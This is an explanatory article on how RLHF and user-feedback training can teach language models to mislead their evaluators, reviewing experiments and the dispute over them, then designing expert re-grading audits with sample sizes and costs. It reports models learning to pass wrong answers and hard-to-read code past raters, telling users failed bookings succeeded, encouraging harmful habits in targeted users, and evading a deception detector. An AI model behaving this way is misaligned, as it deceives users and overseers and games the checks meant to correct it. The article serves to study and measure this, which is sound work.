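# Audits and disclosures that could measure how often production AI models mislead their evaluators

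## How training can teach a model to mislead its evaluators, and why the rate in deployed models is unknown

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models in two stages. In the first, a model learns to predict an enormous body of writing, which gives it wide knowledge but no habit of answering questions or following instructions. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training consists of judging what the model writes and making the approved kind of writing more likely.

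The result therefore depends on the judge. The judge's random mistakes mostly average out, but if the judge regularly prefers a confident wrong answer to an awkward right one, the model can learn that preference. In laboratory experiments, some models have become better at winning approval without becoming better at the task. Nobody outside the companies that build them knows how often this has happened in production models, which the public and paying customers use.

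### From ratings to rewards

The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer pays people, called raters, to compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, usually under a time limit. Training needs far more judgements than a company could buy from people, so the developer uses the raters' choices, called preference data, to train a second model. This reward model predicts how raters would choose and gives every output a score. In the usual statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted choice. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 1 means that raters should pick the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the assistant over many rounds to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote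 before.

Developers also train models on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, and on the verdicts of automated graders, which are language models instructed to judge outputs. An "evaluator" is any person or system whose judgement determines what training rewards.

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes two versions. The first sorts the list and returns the middle entry, with tidy comments and a confident explanation. It fails on most lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle entries. The second is correct for both odd and even lengths, but it is longer and has a rambling explanation. A rater with a few minutes to spend tries both on the list 3, 1, 2, gets the right answer each time, and picks the tidy one. The preference data now include a win for the tidy version but no record of the bug the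 rater missed. If many raters choose the same way, the reward model learns to give such code high scores, and the assistant learns to write it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this step. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the algebra holds for any trait of an output. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each output like this:

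new probability = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trait becomes more common exactly when outputs with it get a larger average multiplier than outputs without it.

Suppose raters pick the tidy but wrong median function 73 times in 100, so that its score is higher by 1, and that before training the model wrote it in answer to 30% of such requests. Optimisation raises that share to 54% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 2, even though the raters' bias is moderate and does not change. The effect nearly disappears if the model hardly ever wrote the faulty version before training. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such score gaps were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

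### An error, a missed error and a learned tendency

An ordinary error is a wrong output, and every model produces some. A missed error is one that the evaluator approves. Neither is evidence of how training affected the model, because a model trained without rater feedback also sometimes writes plausible nonsense, and a tired rater will miss mistakes whatever their cause.

Researchers worry that post-training makes models produce more errors that evaluators miss, because those errors earned high scores. Establishing this requires comparing a model with its earlier version. A single output is not enough, and neither is a high number of missed errors on one day, since the subject may just be hard to check.

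Neither the model nor the developer has to intend this. The formula has no term for the model's goals or beliefs, and the developer in the median example did nothing unusual. Researchers who say that a model "misleads" its evaluators in this sense are describing the effect on the evaluators. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already proved that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when evaluators see only part of what happened.

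### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human judges to test whether a standard RLHF pipeline would produce a misleading model without anyone intending it. Earlier studies had mostly produced such models on purpose, for instance by prompting a model to deceive. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

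The team used two tasks for which it had answer keys. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of about 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

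The training rewards imitated human judgement. For QuALITY, the team tried a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the outputs of two models. Because the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for APPS, it first watched how its subjects checked programs. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

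The human study took 150 hours. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance platform Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each QuALITY output and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test inputs. Participants earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

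After RLHF the subjects approved more outputs in all three settings, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely moved. Wen and colleagues also computed the evaluator false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
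|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The first and last rises are in percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives them as "24.1%" and "18.3%" and people often repeat them that way. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%.

The rise came from a change in the models' mistakes, not from less effort by the subjects. Subjects used their full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The QuALITY model had always invented evidence, but after RLHF the invented evidence looked relevant, and in one case subjects accepted made-up economic statistics. The APPS programs became harder to read, with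 fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on testing. One program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed all four that a student wrote for it, and the student was fully confident that it was correct.

When the team trained on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, the models improved at the tasks and the false-positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The team also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on a cue, but it did no better than chance on the RLHF model. A method that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

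### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) wanted to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They first reproduced the original training result for QuALITY with the general reward model, in which reward rose and correctness fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which led them to examine the code.

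The program had cut each story to a small fraction of its length before the model received it. An estimated 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but the main text does not draw attention to the omission. When the model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can only make the model more persuasive.

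Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup and trained again. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy climbing from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

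That seriously weakens the original result, but the critics re-ran only one of the three settings, and neither headline figure comes from it. The 24.1-point figure comes from the setting with the task-specific reward model, which also lacked the story, but nobody retrained that model with the repair. The 18.3-point figure comes from the programming task. The critics found that the code for that task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not repeat the training. They did not repeat the human study for any setting, arguing that this was unnecessary because a model must learn to fool the reward model before it can fool people in this way.

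The repair also leaves some doubt about what removed the effect. In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but again cut the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy fell back close to guessing, but reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. Missing text alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed, but the critics did not have the computing budget to find out which.

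The original team stands by its claim. In a written reply, it said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. Hiding the story was meant to simulate people who have too little time to check every answer against a long article. The team said it had not prompted or trained the models to deceive, or explicitly rewarded deception. It added that common training software also cuts long texts short. It conceded that leading developers might have enough computing power to avoid this, but said many other companies might not.

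The reply defends the experiment reasonably well but its numbers less well. The reward model can check much less than the hurried rater it stands for, because a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation in a long passage, and the reward model doesn't have the passage. The concession about leading developers also matters, since they make the models that most people use. Both sides agree that training on flawed judgements can produce misleading models, but they disagree about how often ordinary RLHF does this, and the experiment now provides little evidence on that question. The answer depends largely on how much of the relevant material evaluators see during production training, which neither side could look up.

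### Other laboratory evidence

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the automated grader. The grader saw the whole problem and the whole solution, which avoids the problem of the missing story. Reward kept rising during training, but accuracy fell after an early improvement because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the grader accepted. The result shows that an evaluator with full information can still accept wrong answers from a more capable model. It does not show that people would have accepted the same solutions, since the grader was a machine.

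*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model as a shopping assistant in a simulated marketplace, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When the model had no information about whether a product had a desirable feature, the share of cases in which it claimed the feature was present rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after training. When its information was that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The direction agrees with the other experiments, but the size of the increase was measured in only one small model, in a simulated marketplace where the truth often disappoints the customer.

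### Paid raters and users

The critics of the QuALITY experiment accept that training on human feedback has already led production models to mislead people, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users. The best-known case is the flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. They consider whether training on paid raters' judgments has the same effect to be a separate and less settled question.

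Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one scenario, the assistant had to book a table or a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and after a few rounds of training the assistant told them that bookings had succeeded when they had not.

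In a second scenario, users asked for support with personal problems, and some would reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users' habits and give everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible, as long as the model could identify them from notes on each user's history.

A model normally cannot tailor its tricks to an individual paid rater, because it has no information about the person who will judge the output. It can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. Users, however, reveal information about themselves in the conversation, and sometimes the model also has a stored memory of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues name one exception among raters, those who chat with the model themselves and so reveal something about their tastes. They also stress that paid raters remain exploitable, because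 they too have limited time and incomplete information.

The two sources of feedback call for different searches. Tricks that work on the average rater should turn up in a random sample of outputs if someone checks it carefully enough. The same sample could miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users. Standard tests barely detected such behaviour in the 2% experiment, where the model's scores on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those before training.

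### Why there is no figure for production models

The experiments don't support using 24 points, or some discounted version of it, as an estimate for the chatbots that people use every day. Most of the models were small, and the tasks were hard for evaluators to check. Wen and colleagues chose most of the outputs in their human study to balance right and wrong answers, whereas the mix in production depends on what people ask and how good the model is. The experiments also always had an answer key, which rarely exists for a request to summarise a contract or plan a course of treatment.

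Production training also differs in ways that could push the rate up or down. Developers combine feedback from raters, users and automated graders with, for some mathematics and code, checks against a known answer. A model that earns most of its reward from reliable checks has less to gain from merely appearing correct. But the leading developers train far more capable models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. The observations made so far do not settle whether these differences raise or lower the rate overall. According to Shapira and colleagues, the existing evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy is mostly observational and does not cleanly separate the possible causes.

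Even the developers may not know the rate. They have the outputs and the evaluators' verdicts, but to measure the rate, someone would have to recheck a sample with more time and expertise than the original evaluator had. A quick look by an engineer is not enough because, as Wen and colleagues point out, engineers are also human evaluators, and the same outputs can fool them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll were able to find the missing stories because the original team had published its code. Outsiders cannot make that kind of check on the leading production models, because the companies keep their training code and preference data private.

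## What has to be counted, how many outputs it takes and what it costs

To measure how often a model misleads its evaluators, an auditor needs to recheck each sampled output to determine whether it is wrong, and find out whether the usual evaluator approved it. With a large enough sample, the auditor can use these two facts to calculate four rates that are easy to confuse. In the formulas below, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that".

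error rate = P(wrong)

evaluator false-positive rate = P(approved | wrong)

approved-but-wrong share = P(wrong) × P(approved | wrong)

share of approved outputs that are wrong = P(wrong | approved) = approved-but-wrong share ÷ P(approved)

Any benchmark with an answer key gives an error rate, but an error rate alone cannot show whether a model misleads anyone. If two models are both wrong 8% of the time, they get the same benchmark score. But if raters approve 20% of the first model's errors and 90% of the second's, errors that raters miss make up 1.6% of the first model's outputs and 7.2% of the second's.

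### A worked example

Suppose a developer replaces a model that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 6% of the time. Raters approve 60% of the old model's errors, 80% of the new model's errors, and 95% of correct outputs from either model.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong and approved | 60 | 48 |
| Wrong and rejected | 40 | 12 |
| Right and approved | 855 | 893 |
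| Evaluator false-positive rate | 60% | 80% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 6.6% | 5.1% |

Users are better off with the new model. The approved-but-wrong share falls from 6% to 4.8%, and an approved output is less likely to be wrong. But the false-positive rate rises by 20 percentage points, and most of the improvement is in errors that raters would have caught anyway, since caught errors fall by 70% and missed errors by only 20%. A team that tracked progress by the mistakes its raters found would greatly overestimate the improvement.

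An audit should therefore report both figures. The approved-but-wrong share measures users' exposure to unnoticed errors. The false-positive rate bears more directly on whether training has taught a model to produce errors that pass inspection, although it can also rise because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

### Showing each output to two panels

A developer's existing records don't contain these numbers. During training, raters judge outputs from unfinished versions of the model, responding to requests the developer chose. After release, users receive new outputs that no rater has seen. Some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they may not be typical.

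The auditor therefore has to create the missing verdicts. Ideally, the auditor draws a random sample of production outputs and shows each one to two panels. One is made up of raters from the developer's usual pool, working with their usual instructions, tools, pay and time limit, and the other of experts with as much time as they need. Neither panel knows which model wrote an output or how the other panel judged it. The experts' verdicts show which outputs are wrong, and the false-positive rate is the share of those outputs that the usual raters judge correct.

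The ordinary raters need to see the same mixture of right and wrong outputs that they would normally see. Showing them only the outputs that the experts had marked wrong would cost less, but the raters would soon become suspicious and approve fewer of them, which would spoil the measurement.

An audit that pays raters a bonus for correct verdicts may also make them look more careful than they are if the developer normally pays them a flat rate. In their experiment, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

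The auditor also has to decide what counts as approval. Wen and colleagues asked their subjects how confident they were that an output was correct, on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and treated anything above 50% as approval. A different cut-off would have given different false-positive rates. The choice distorts a comparison less if the auditor fixes it beforehand and uses it for both models.

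The same design works when the evaluator is a machine. An automated grader that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can replace the ordinary panel. A reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to those of other outputs for the same request, so the auditor can pair each wrong output with a correct one for that request and count how often the reward model scores the wrong one higher. This costs almost nothing once the experts have done their work, but it requires access to the reward model, which developers seldom publish.

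### How many outputs the audit needs

Any difference between two samples could be due to luck. By convention, statisticians accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that exists (the power). The standard formula for comparing two proportions is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

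Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The result, n, is the number of *wrong* outputs needed from each model, since a false-positive rate is calculated only from wrong outputs.

Distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 79 wrong outputs per model. The old model in the example is wrong 10% of the time, so the experts must re-grade about 790 of its outputs to find 79 errors. The new model is wrong 6% of the time, so they must re-grade about 1,320 of its outputs. The audit needs roughly 2,100 outputs in all.

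Telling 60% from 65% takes many more outputs, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference. It takes about 1,470 wrong outputs per model, or roughly 39,000 re-graded outputs in all.

Laboratory experiments largely avoid this problem. Wen and colleagues could use only 250 questions per task because their questions were hard and their sample was mostly balanced. A random sample of 250 outputs from the new model in the example would contain about 15 errors. The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model is wrong only 1% of the time, the experts have to re-grade about 7,900 outputs to find 79 errors.

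The number of outputs needed also depends on which rate the audit compares. To establish that the approved-but-wrong share had fallen from 6% to 4.8%, the auditor would need about 5,600 outputs from each model, or 11,100 in all. An audit of 2,100 outputs could therefore show that the new model's errors were more likely to pass inspection without showing whether users received fewer approved-but-wrong outputs. Measuring the share in the new model alone takes fewer outputs, about 1,760 for a margin of one percentage point either way at 95% confidence.

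A larger sample reduces random error but not mistakes by the experts. Suppose the experts catch every real error but also wrongly condemn 2% of correct outputs, and the true false-positive rate is 60% for both models. Ordinary raters approve nearly all of the wrongly condemned outputs because they are correct. The new model makes fewer real errors, so these outputs make up a larger share of its apparent errors. The measured false-positive rate is therefore about 65% for the old model and 68% for the new one, a three-point rise caused by the experts' mistakes. This hardly matters when the audit is looking for a 20-point difference, but it could account for more than half of a 5-point difference.

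### What the experts cost

The largest expense is the experts' time. Contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code for OpenAI took a median of about 50 minutes per example (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). At an assumed $100 an hour, the audit of 2,100 outputs would cost about $176,000 and the audit of 39,000 about $3.3 million.

Current pay rates suggest that $100 is a reasonable assumption. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert contractors, gives its average contracted rate as $90 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks such companies' public job boards, gives the same figure as the median advertised for mathematics and science work open to US residents in early December 2026. For coding, it gives a median of $60, with typical pay between $35 and $140. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026),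 which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives much higher rates of $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $400 for civil rights lawyers.

The client pays more than the contractor earns, because the supplier takes a share. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. On that basis, an expert who earns $90 an hour costs the client about $130 to $150. The table uses the middle of that range.

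| Hourly rate | Cost per output at 50 minutes | Telling 60% from 80% | Telling 60% from 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (median for coding) | $50 | $105,000 | $2.0 million |
| $90 (Mercor's average) | $75 | $158,000 | $2.9 million |
| $100 (assumed above) | $83 | $176,000 | $3.3 million |
| $138 (Mercor's average plus its share) | $115 | $243,000 | $4.5 million |
| $400 (best-paid lawyers) | $333 | $702,000 | $13.0 million |

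The review time is less certain than the hourly rates. The 50-minute figure comes from contractors writing critiques of code, and McAleese and colleagues observed that they still sometimes lacked the knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with particular programming libraries. Checking a date or a unit conversion might take five minutes, while a long contract could take most of a day. The totals change in proportion to the review time.

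Advertised rates also vary widely within a field. For medicine and nursing, AITraining.jobs found medians of $37 an hour on one platform and $180 on another. Some of the cheaper work probably requires less expertise, and a cheaper panel that makes the same mistakes as the ordinary raters would defeat the purpose of the audit.

The panel of ordinary raters adds little to the cost. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts average pay for AI trainers at about $31 an hour in early 2026. Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes per program, and at that pace one verdict costs about $5. One ordinary rater per output would therefore add roughly $11,000 to the smaller audit, and even three per output would cost much less than the experts.

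For an academic group, $158,000 is a substantial grant and $2.9 million is probably unaffordable. Neither is a large sum for the companies that develop the leading models. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor alone pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day to produce training data, which is more than the experts' total pay for the larger audit.

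### Looking where the errors are

Experts who check a simple random sample spend most of their time confirming that correct outputs are correct. The auditor can reduce this time by running an automated grader over a much larger pool of outputs and sending the experts a higher proportion of those it flags as suspect than of the rest.

Suppose 600 of 10,000 outputs from the new model are wrong, and the grader flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 1,420 outputs, of which 480 are wrong, and leaves 8,580 unflagged, of which 120 are wrong. The experts re-grade every flagged output and a random tenth of the rest, 2,278 in all. They can expect to find 492 errors, 480 among the flagged outputs and 12 among the others. A simple random sample of the same size would contain about 137 errors.

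The 492 errors aren't a representative sample of the model's errors, because the audit over-sampled flagged ones. To correct for this, the auditor divides each output's contribution to the total by its chance of selection. The 480 flagged errors count once each and the 12 unflagged errors count ten times each, which gives 480 + 120 = 600, the correct total.

An audit should include unflagged outputs, even though experts have to read about 70 of them to find one error. Those errors have already got past one evaluator and may be especially likely to get past others. Suppose that ordinary raters approve 75% of the flagged errors and all of the unflagged ones. The true false-positive rate is then 80%, but an audit of only the flagged outputs would measure 75%. The bias would be worse if the developer had used a similar grader during training, because the model could have learned to make errors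 that such graders miss.

Each of the 12 unflagged errors is weighted to stand for ten, so chance differences among them have a large effect on the result. If raters approve flagged and unflagged errors at the same rate, the 492 errors are only as informative as about 214 from a simple random sample, though that is still more than 137. Re-grading 72% of the flagged outputs and 15% of the others would take the same number of reviews and raise the equivalent slightly, to about 242. Using this approach for both models would cut the audit for a 5-point difference from 39,000 re-graded outputs to about 22,600, and the experts' pay at $90 an hour from $2.9 million to $1.7 million.

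Stratified sampling means dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each group separately. If the sample is divided badly among the groups, the estimate can be less accurate than one made without stratification. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to benchmark questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. The model was right 80.5% of the time. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. Taking the same number of answers from every group, regardless of size, raised the error to about 4.6 points. For a simple random sample of 200, the standard formula gives an error of about 2.8 points.

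The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its real accuracy, but this did not bias the estimates, because Choi and colleagues used it only to form the groups. For the same reason, an automated grader can be useful even if its verdicts are not reliable enough to replace an expert's, though the verdicts must carry some information. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a grader in commercial use that checked database queries written by a language model. Its agreement with human judges had a kappa of 0.04, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Screening with it would have been close to picking outputs at random, and finding this out required comparing its verdicts with people's.

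### Prediction-powered inference

The grader's verdicts can also improve the estimate itself. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023, combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions. For an error rate, the calculation is:

estimate = error rate in the re-graded sample + λ × (flag rate in all outputs − flag rate in the re-graded sample)

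Suppose the experts re-grade a random 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs and find that 5.5% are wrong. The grader flags 14.2% of all outputs but only 13.2% of those 1,000. The sample happens to contain too few flagged outputs, so 5.5% is probably a little low.

The weight λ determines how far to adjust the estimate for a gap in flag rates. In this example, 33.8% of flagged outputs and 1.4% of unflagged ones are wrong, so each extra flag implies about 0.324 extra errors. With λ at 0.324, the one-percentage-point gap raises the estimate from 5.5% to about 5.8%.

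A biased grader does not bias the result, because a grader that flags too many outputs does so in both the sample and the whole pool, and the difference between the two flag rates is still zero on average. A useless grader gets a weight near zero, which leaves an ordinary expert audit. To get the false-positive rate, the auditor estimates the approved-but-wrong share and the error rate in this way, then divides the first by the second.

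How much expert time this saves depends on how strongly the grader's verdicts correlate with the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives sample-size formulas that reduce to the standard ones when the predictions are uninformative. Its rule of thumb is that the number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction R², the square of the correlation between predictions and true labels, so an R² of 0.5 halves the number. This applies when the pool of predictions is much larger than the labelled sample.

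A correlation that high is hard to reach when errors are rare. The grader in the example catches 80% of errors and clears 90% of correct outputs, but two-thirds of its flags are false alarms, so R² is only about 0.23. It would save the auditor less than a quarter of the expert labels needed to estimate the error rate. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices between two chatbot outputs 68% of the time. That level of agreement would save about 13% of the labels if people chose each side equally often and there were no ties.

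Choi and colleagues reached a less encouraging result. On a benchmark of text questions, the automated judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of 56 combinations of a model and a judge. On a second benchmark, which included images, it never did. An audit using the best judge needed about 30% fewer labels than a plain random audit. Using another judge, whose verdicts were right 84% of the time, would have required four times as many labels as using no judge.

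The difference comes mostly from the method. Choi and colleagues used human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, then used those rates to correct its overall approval rate. When nearly all outputs are correct, even a small uncertainty about the judge's false-alarm rate is large relative to the rate of real errors. By their formula, using the grader in the example above would more than triple the number of human labels needed, whereas prediction-powered inference with a suitable λ reduces it by 23%. An auditor with a mediocre grader should therefore start from an expert estimate and use the grader only to adjust it.

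*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) combines prediction-powered inference with selective re-grading. Its method uses the two judges' relative costs and the cheap judge's expected error on each output to calculate how often to consult the expensive one. In the most favourable comparison, which estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, the method reached a given accuracy with about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive judge in that test was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. Human specialists' verdicts will usually be harder for a cheap grader to predict. The method also saved money when tested on human judgements of whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document, but choosing outputs by their expected difficulty was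 only slightly better there than choosing them at random.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used real human labels in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. For each output in turn, their system decides whether to request a human label, and it requests them more often where earlier labels suggest that the answer is hard to predict. Every output has some chance of being selected, so the reweighting remains valid. On Chatbot Arena data, the system needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

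The standard formula behind the sample sizes given earlier requires the auditor to guess the error rate and both false-positive rates before starting, and to keep to the planned number of outputs. Auditors who check the results as they come in, and stop once they see a difference, will report too many differences that don't exist. Gao and colleagues' confidence ranges remain valid at every point in the audit, so an auditor can re-grade a few hundred outputs, look at the result, and pay for more only if the range is still too wide.

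## Expert re-grading of outputs

Every rate in such an audit depends on the experts' verdicts. Those verdicts can be unreliable because even good specialists disagree, have gaps in their knowledge and believe plausible mistakes.

### A protocol

The random sample should come from all the model's outputs in a fixed period, such as a month, and the experts should see each output with the conversation that led to it. Neither the developer nor users should choose the sample, since a developer might pick flattering outputs and users might send in the strangest ones.

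Next, the auditor has to remove personal data. Software can find most names, addresses and account numbers, and a person should check for what it misses. Replacing details with placeholders works better than deleting them, because an expert cannot check the notice period in a contract with missing dates. Some conversations, such as those containing a detailed medical history, identify a person whatever is removed, so the audit has to exclude them. The audit report should state how many it excluded, because errors may be unusually common or harmful in them.

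The experts don't see the original ratings, because an expert who knows that a rater approved an answer may look less hard for mistakes. The model's name is also hidden, but experts may still recognise a model by its style. To test this, the auditor can ask them at the end to guess which model wrote each output and check whether they did better than chance.

The experts also need a written definition of "wrong" before they start, and a way to mark outputs they cannot judge. In OpenAI's study of code review (McAleese et al.), contractors declined about 4% of tasks, mostly because the text was not in English or the task was broken. A share that small can still make the error rate uncertain. If experts find errors in 6% of outputs and cannot judge another 4%, the error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 10%.

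Graders need time and tools most when an output looks finished. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI and human work on freelance projects. One project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture but made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the picture could easily have approved the work. The Center built an automated judge that opens the files in real applications, as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

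Two experts should judge each output without consulting each other. If they disagree, a third specialist, the adjudicator, reads both sets of reasons and decides. Suppose that each expert misses 15% of real errors and wrongly condemns 2% of correct outputs, that their mistakes are independent, and that the adjudicator settles 95% of disputes correctly. For 1,000 outputs, 60 of them wrong, the expected results are:

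| | One expert | Two experts and an adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors found | 51 | 58 |
| Correct outputs condemned | 19 | 2 |
| Reviews needed | 1,000 | about 2,050 |

With one expert, more than a quarter of the apparent errors are not errors. Adding a second expert roughly doubles the total pay for the experts, which is nearly all the extra cost because the adjudicator reads only about 50 outputs.

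The last step is to measure the experts themselves. The auditor takes outputs known to be correct, inserts errors into some of them, and mixes all of them into the experts' work. The share of inserted errors that the experts catch is called *s* below, and the share of untouched correct outputs that they condemn is *f*. The auditor can then correct the measured error rate:

true error rate = (measured error rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

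If the experts call 5.3% of the sampled outputs wrong, catch 80% of the planted errors and wrongly reject 0.5% of the correct outputs, the true error rate is about 6%. But if only 100 errors were planted, the actual catch rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, and that uncertainty alone puts the true error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.7%.

Planting good errors takes skill. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describe it as if they had found it in a review. The contractors could consult an AI critic while they worked, and the team asked them to keep only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably subtler. On average, the planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than bugs that raters had already caught in ordinary ChatGPT outputs. Neither set is typical of a model's errors, because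 the ordinary bugs were easy enough for raters to catch and the contractors made the planted ones difficult on purpose.

### OpenAI's second look at "flawless" training data

The closest precedent for such an audit is OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 it trained in 2024 to write critiques of ChatGPT's outputs and so help raters catch more errors. To test it, the team measured how well people find errors unaided, then re-examined part of ChatGPT's training data.

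The reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, the figure used in the cost estimates above. They still missed many of the inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when the team prompted it to look for problems.

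McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse than the models mainly because, working alone, they made fewer comments on each program. The next most important reason was gaps in their knowledge, followed by the difficulty of the bugs. The team thought it "surely possible" to find people who would beat the models. An audit would need such people, matched to the subject.

A critic model can also help the experts, but it can mislead them too. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, though they still reported some. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about a problem that the model invented.

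The study's most direct evidence on missed errors is in one paragraph late in the paper. The team took a large share of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, although CriticGPT had trained on critiques of code. CriticGPT wrote one critique of each output, and if the critique identified a problem, a person reviewed the output with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

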